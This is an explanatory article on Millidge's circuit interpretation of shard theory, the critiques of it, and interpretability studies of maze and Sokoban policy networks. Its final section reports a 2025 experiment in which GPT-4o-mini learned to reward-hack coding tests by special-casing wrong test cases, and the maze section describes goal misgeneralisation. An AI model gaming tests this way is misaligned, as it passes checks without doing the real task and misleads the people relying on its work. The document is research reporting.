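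Pope later described shards broadly enough to include both kinds of bid. In a June 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, he said that shards steer "the sorts of plans or behaviors you output". He added that a person's current thoughts can be part of the context that activates a shard, and that the shard can influence what they think next. When the interviewer asked whether a single shard can both suggest options and judge them, he said there was no evidence for preferring one answer over the other.

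Millidge's model therefore describes the reflexive baby better than the planning one. It leaves out how shards could favor an unfamiliar action because of its expected results. That ability is also what would make an agent with shards hard to predict in new situations. Millidge's model can account for part of this if its "actions" include steps of thought. For example, when a language model reasons in writing, a circuit that raises the logits of certain words can steer the plan being written, and the plan as a whole may be new even though the circuit acts only on the next word.

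Millidge's translation also changes what counts as a single shard. Pope and Turner group computations by the kind of reward that produced them, while Millidge groups them by how they connect inside the network. Grabbing a juice pouch and crying until an adult brings one could both stem from the taste of sugar, and so belong to the same juice-shard, but rely on largely unrelated circuits. A researcher who found two separate subnetworks might therefore have found only one shard in the original sense.

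### Lang's version

Leon Lang, in *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* (January 2023), broke the theory into separate claims and gave his opinion of each. He adopted the additive version of Millidge's model and linked to Millidge's post for the details. In Lang's account, a new situation that resembles several past ones may activate the computations reinforced in each. These computations run largely independently, and each produces high log probabilities for certain actions. The last layer of the network adds the log probabilities together and applies softmax. For people, Lang suggested thinking of "drives" towards actions instead of log probabilities.

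His opinion of this claim was "I don't know", and he thought studying the inside of policy networks would be more worthwhile than speculating further. He treated bidding for plans through a world model as a separate claim, which he considered much less formalised. Millidge's post doesn't make this distinction.

Lang also pointed out a gap in the definition of a shard. If an agent does something useless just before an action that earns reward, training will probably strengthen both behaviors. The useless habit is then part of the network, at least for a while, but it is not part of a shard if shards consist of computations that helped obtain reward. So even a network with cleanly separated circuits could contain circuits that are not shards.

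### Does the brain work this way?

In a footnote, Millidge asked whether the brain has anything like competing shards. He looked mainly at the basal ganglia, which help select actions as part of a loop from the cortex through the basal ganglia and thalamus and back to the cortex. The basal ganglia have a "Go" pathway that promotes particular actions or plans and a "No-Go" pathway that inhibits them. Millidge saw some shard-like competition between these pathways.

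But the brain also seems to separate choosing an action from carrying it out. The basal ganglia mostly choose the action, while the motor cortex and some deeper structures contain the circuitry for the movement. As far as Millidge knew, the motor cortex does not have the same level of competition between behaviours, although other researchers have proposed that it does. The separation between choosing and carrying out actions fits poorly with the idea that each shard contains the circuitry for a whole behaviour.

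Millidge was also not confident about how the basal ganglia learn. In the classic account, they do model-free reinforcement learning by comparing predicted reward with actual reward. Millidge had come to largely disagree with this account. He noted that many learning algorithms, including policy gradients, are consistent with the prediction-error signals found in dopamine neurons. Those neurons also seem to represent several reward functions, which could allow much more flexible learning.

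Millidge also considered behavioural evidence from the Stroop task, in which people see the name of a colour printed in ink of another colour, such as "red" in blue ink, and have to name the ink colour. Reading the word is so automatic that suppressing it takes effort. This looks like two learned behaviours competing, as shard theory would suggest, but Millidge pointed out that the conflict could instead be between a quick, amortised response and a slower process that works out the answer step by step. A brain with a single learned policy and a planner could show the same interference whenever the two disagreed.

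## Whether the claim can be tested, and what tests have found

Millidge called his claims about circuits "empirical questions that can be answered". Several readers of shard theory doubted that the theory as a whole was definite enough to test.

### Complaints about the theory

In December 2022, two weeks after Millidge's post appeared, the AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan published a summary of shard theory in nine theses, with his reservations about each. He too wanted a more detailed model of agents than "maximises a utility function". But he had found no precise definition of a shard or procedure for identifying the shards in an agent, and he did not know how he would recognise one in a neural network or even in himself. As far as he could tell, the theory also left open what form bids take, how the planner works and how bids combine into an action.

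Fabien Roger asked what shard theory predicts that a standard design does not. He compared it to AlphaGo, where one part of the system estimates how good a position is. Shard theory seemed to him to replace that part with a collection of shards. He could not see what difference this made, since neural networks often learn to respond differently in different contexts anyway.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo was harsher, calling shard theory "not a theory, or even a hypothesis". He thought it mostly relabelled the default view in machine learning that neural networks are sets of heuristics. He wanted an account of how simple heuristics combine into larger units that pursue goals, an old idea he traced to Marvin Minsky's *Society of Mind*. Pope and Turner were so keen to deny that agents are rational maximisers, he argued, that they ignored how a rational agent could emerge from shards. Another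 commenter was more sympathetic but also thought the theory did not explain how rules such as "if a diamond is nearby, go to it" develop into shards that negotiate like rational agents.

A LessWrong reviewer of Pope and Turner's essay thought that most of its claims were at least roughly true, but that almost none of the true ones were new. Most, the reviewer said, had already appeared in work on predictive processing, which treats the brain as a prediction machine, or in models of the mind as many agents. The reviewer thought the new claims, such as the one about what genes cannot specify, were confused. They credited the essay with getting people to think about the structure of human values, but complained that its vocabulary made the older research harder to find.

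Turner replied to Ngo in March 2024, agreeing that there was a substantial gap and saying he had "burned out before I could get past the 101-level content". He was tired of hearing that everyone already knew this, often from people who did not seem to understand it. Theoretical progress also seemed less important to him because he "hadn't even empirically confirmed" his basic suspicion that real systems develop several shards for different situations, so he had turned to experiments. But he rejected the charge of relabelling. To him, "a set of heuristics" suggests a collection of shallow statistical functions, whereas shards interlock and gradually build up intelligence.

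Millidge's version partly meets Chan's request by defining what kind of thing a shard is, which suggests how to look for one, but it doesn't specify how independent a part must be to count. It also answers Ngo's charge of relabelling, because Millidge's claim would be false if a network consisted of heuristics but was still one big circuit. Turner's defence is therefore awkward for Millidge, since the more tightly heuristics interlock, the closer a network comes to being one big circuit, the alternative Millidge contrasted with shard theory. Millidge's post does not address Ngo's main question of how goal-directed agents emerge.

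The post drew modest attention, with 38 points and 5 comments on LessWrong's index page *Shard Theory*. The same page lists Lang's analysis at 85 points, Chan's at 138, and Pope and Turner's original essay at 235.

### What Millidge had to go on

In 2022, Millidge judged the evidence from interpretability to be mixed. The best-understood network was InceptionV1, an image classifier that Chris Olah and his collaborators had studied in detail. Its early layers detect simple features such as curves, later layers combine these into fur detectors, and still later layers combine those into dog detectors. Features in higher layers tend to depend on many features in lower ones. Millidge thought this looked closer to one big circuit than to shards, although he added in the LessWrong version that some branches of the network seemed to specialise in particular kinds of visual input.

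Millidge saw more reason to expect separate parts in transformers, the networks behind modern language models. Researchers had isolated a circuit for induction, which continues a pattern from earlier in the text, and another for identifying indirect objects, which completes "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Millidge suggested two possible reasons for the difference from InceptionV1. Transformers have many more parameters, and each layer adds its output to a running total, which might let circuits contribute side by side. He warned that researchers understood transformers much less well than InceptionV1.

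None of this evidence bore directly on Millidge's claim. The image classifier learned from labelled pictures and the language models learned by predicting text, so no reward had shaped their circuits. Finding one circuit for one task also does not show how entangled the rest of the network is. Millidge knew of almost no studies of the internals of reasonably large policy gradient networks, and he called for more.

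### The maze and the cheese

The first detailed study of this kind, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), came within months from a group that Turner supervised. The study examined a network that Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained with a policy gradient method. The network has 3.5 million parameters, takes an image of the whole maze as input, and controls a mouse in the maze. During training, the mouse received a reward of 10 for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right.

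When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top-right corner. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, which means the agent still acts competently in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers did not intend.

The group first tried to predict which way the mouse would go. They took about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at some point, which they called the decision square. Always guessing "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time. A statistical model was right 82.4% of the time, with over a third fewer errors, using three distances: from the cheese to the corner, from the decision square to the cheese in a straight line, and from the decision square to the cheese in steps. In one maze the mouse made a four-square detour for cheese near the corner, but in another it would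 not make a two-square detour for cheese further from the corner.

Straight-line distance mattered even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps. This is odd for an agent that only wants cheese as soon as possible, since the mouse cannot walk through walls. Turner had proposed looking for this effect before the project began, because shard theory suggested that seeing nearby cheese would activate cheese-seeking. This partly answers the complaint that the theory makes no predictions. However, in the comments on their first write-up, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (March 2023), the researchers reported that straight-line distance did not improve predictions in some analyses of a second set of 10,000 runs, and that they did not know why.

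The stronger evidence comes from inside the network, because behaviour alone cannot show that the network has several goals. A single calculation that weighed the cheese against the corner could produce the same pattern of choices.

### Editing the mouse's target

About halfway through, the network has 128 channels. Each is a 16-by-16 grid of numbers, called activations, that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. The researchers looked at these maps and found 11 channels whose high values moved when the cheese moved.

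To test what those channels do, they ran the network on one maze but replaced the 11 channels' values with values recorded in another. If the channels carry only the cheese's position, the swap should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the most likely move at the decision square 40% of the time when the cheese was in different places, and 11% of the time when it was in the same place. The channels therefore carry mostly the cheese's position, along with some other information.

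An earlier version of this test, reported in the March write-up, gave a weaker result than Turner expected. The swap changed move probabilities by an average of 1.26% when the cheese was in a different place and 0.88% when it was in the same place. These averages covered every square in the maze, and on most squares the mouse would take the same step wherever it was going. The later test looked only at the fork, where the destination affects the next step.

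The researchers could also steer the mouse by setting just one of that layer's 32,768 activations, in a single channel, to a high value. The mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze, though this worked better for targets near the route to the top-right corner than for those far from it. They measured the effect by averaging the probability of each correct step along the path to a target. On 13-by-13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the real cheese worked better still, so the network must also track cheese in ways the researchers had not found.

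They also recorded all the activations at that layer for a maze with and without cheese, and called the difference the cheese vector. Subtracting it from the network's activations made the mouse much less likely to go to the cheese. It usually headed towards the top right instead. Adding a similar "top-right vector" made the mouse more likely to go to the top-right corner. Applying both changes together produced both effects, and the researchers were surprised that the changes did not interfere with each other.

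This is close to the removal test for Millidge's claim. The result counts against the idea of one big circuit, because the mouse could still find its way through the maze. By contrast, adding random numbers of similar size made its behaviour somewhat incoherent. But the edits did not work in both directions: adding the cheese vector did not increase cheese-seeking, and subtracting the top-right vector did not reduce corner-seeking.

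### Did they find a shard?

A commenter on the March write-up asked why the group regarded the edited channel as part of the mouse's motivation to seek cheese, rather than its belief about where the cheese is. Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as removing the cheese from the image of the maze. A cheese vector from one maze worked in another if the cheese was in about the same place, but usually not otherwise. Both results suggest that the edit prevents the rest of the network from detecting the cheese.

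Turner replied that motivation must consist of parts that do not look like motivation. He defined a cheese-seeking motivation as whatever part of the computation draws the mouse to a place that normally matches the cheese's location, and said the channel is part of that computation. One of his collaborators added that different cheese channels seem to start computations that encourage cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions. The commenter agreed that motivation must reduce to simpler parts but doubted that editing beliefs would give reliable control over an agent capable of complicated plans, and Turner shared that doubt.

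Turner's definition is reasonable, but Millidge's distinction between behavioural and perceptual shards depends on what the commenter asked about. The 11 channels look more perceptual than behavioural. A behavioural cheese-shard would include the circuitry that turns the cheese's position into moves. The group said in March that they did not yet deeply understand how the rest of the network used any of the channels, and they had not isolated a circuit for seeking the corner either.

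A July 2023 follow-up by another researcher, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, examined the last convolutional layer of the same network, much closer to the output. Many channels there represent simple directions, such as "go up" or "go left". Following these channels leads to the cheese when it is in the top-right block, but they often point to the corner when the cheese is elsewhere. Cheese-seeking and corner-seeking therefore appear to use the same movement channels, and the network seems to have largely selected a destination before the final softmax. This resembles Millidge's alternative, in which a network chooses what to do before working out the movements. The evidence is not decisive, because separate cheese and corner circuits could also add their outputs together in these direction channels.

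The maze network is also a limited test of how rewards create shards. The mouse earned only one kind of reward, for reaching cheese near the corner, so under Pope and Turner's definition, cheese-seeking and corner-seeking might both belong to one shard. Millidge was thinking of agents rewarded for many objectives, where there would be more reason to expect separate circuits.

Turner thought his group had found the shards it looked for, and said he would not have tried the project without shard theory. The study is strong evidence that the network is not hopelessly entangled and that one fixed goal does not describe its behaviour well. It is weaker evidence that the network has separate circuits that each produce a rewarded behaviour.

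### A planner inside a Sokoban network

A later study found a network with clearly identifiable parts that do not correspond to separate rewarded behaviours. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examined a network trained by model-free reinforcement learning to play Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player cannot pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network is recurrent, meaning it passes information from one round of computation to the next.

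The researchers found "path channels", each representing a direction. A high activation at a square means the player will push a box in that channel's direction if the box reaches that square. Together, the channels contain a route for each box. The connections between channels encode how each push changes a box's position, which is part of a model of how the game works.

Suppose a box is three squares to the left of its target, with a wall between them. The network starts building a route rightwards from the box and another backwards from the target. At the wall, the network puts negative values into the channels. The connections that extended the route then carry these values back along it and erase its last few steps, so that a route around the wall can replace it. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* describes this as a form of backtracking, a standard technique in search programs.

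In this case, model-free training produced a network that plans, a possibility Millidge had raised when he discussed mesa-optimisers. Because the network is recurrent, it can continue a plan over many rounds, so his doubt about planning within a single pass does not apply. It can also assemble a new route for a new puzzle, which makes its behaviour hard to describe as a set of stored responses.

The Sokoban network does not match any of Millidge's pictures well. Its parts have distinct jobs, which is evidence against his picture of one big circuit, but those jobs are steps in making a plan. The closest of his pictures is a network that decides what to do before choosing its movements. Solving the puzzle is the only objective in Sokoban, so the study cannot show whether an agent with several objectives would develop competing shards that use such a planner, as Pope and Turner expected.

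### The 2025 debate over credit

Both of these networks are tiny compared with a language model. In 2025, an experiment on language models restarted the argument about shard theory's value. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner tested whether a model could learn to cheat from examples in which it never cheated.

The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, programming problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. One problem asked for the smallest of three numbers, and the incorrect test gave 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. A program could pass that test only by treating it as a special case, which the researchers counted as a hack. When they told the model to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing, it produced hacks 28% of the time. They kept only the 146 honest solutions. Then they trained the model on those solutions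 and the reasoning that preceded them, but removed the instruction that had encouraged hacking.

After training, the model hacked more often on new problems of the same kind. Training on the same solutions with the instruction left in made it hack less. The increase probably occurred because the training rewarded the model's thoughts about cheating in its reasoning along with the right answers. The model mentioned the test cases in half of the reasoning passages and stated an intention to pass them in 32%. In the example about the smallest number, it considered building a workaround before it wrote the correct program.

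The same examples increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked a lot to begin with. In every model, though, removing the instruction led to more hacking than leaving it in.

Turner called the result a win for the idea that reward reinforces the computations that led to it. He had originally suggested that perfect labels might still lead to bad behaviour, and he gave himself and Pope credit for an idea he thought few others had held before 2022. Oliver Daniels objected that, well before then, people had widely discussed policies that earn high reward for the wrong reasons. Daniels thought shard theory had made careful thinking about how rewards shape a model more prominent and exciting.

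Another comment in the thread said that shard theory had put more emphasis on how much the order of events in training affects the result, and on messy heuristics over tidy goals. The commenter found both useful, but thought that broad claims of novelty distracted from the more interesting scientific question of how much the order really matters. Someone else suggested that the good parts of shard theory basically explain policy gradients to people working on AI safety, but that those people had needed the explanation, so Pope and Turner deserved credit for it. A third commenter defended Turner by arguing that many people might have predicted the result once they heard the design, but that coming up with an experiment worth running is harder, and shard theory had helped with that.

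The objection most relevant to Millidge came from a commenter who said that Turner's slogan combines two claims. The first is that training on a written line of reasoning makes the model more likely to reason that way again, which the experiment supports. The second is that training strengthens the internal computation that produced the words. This doesn't necessarily follow from the first, because training favours whatever change most easily makes those words more likely, and that change could strengthen a different computation. The commenter still thought the second claim was probably true to a large extent. Millidge's account depends on the second claim because his shards are internal circuits, but Azarbal and colleagues did not examine the model's internal computations.
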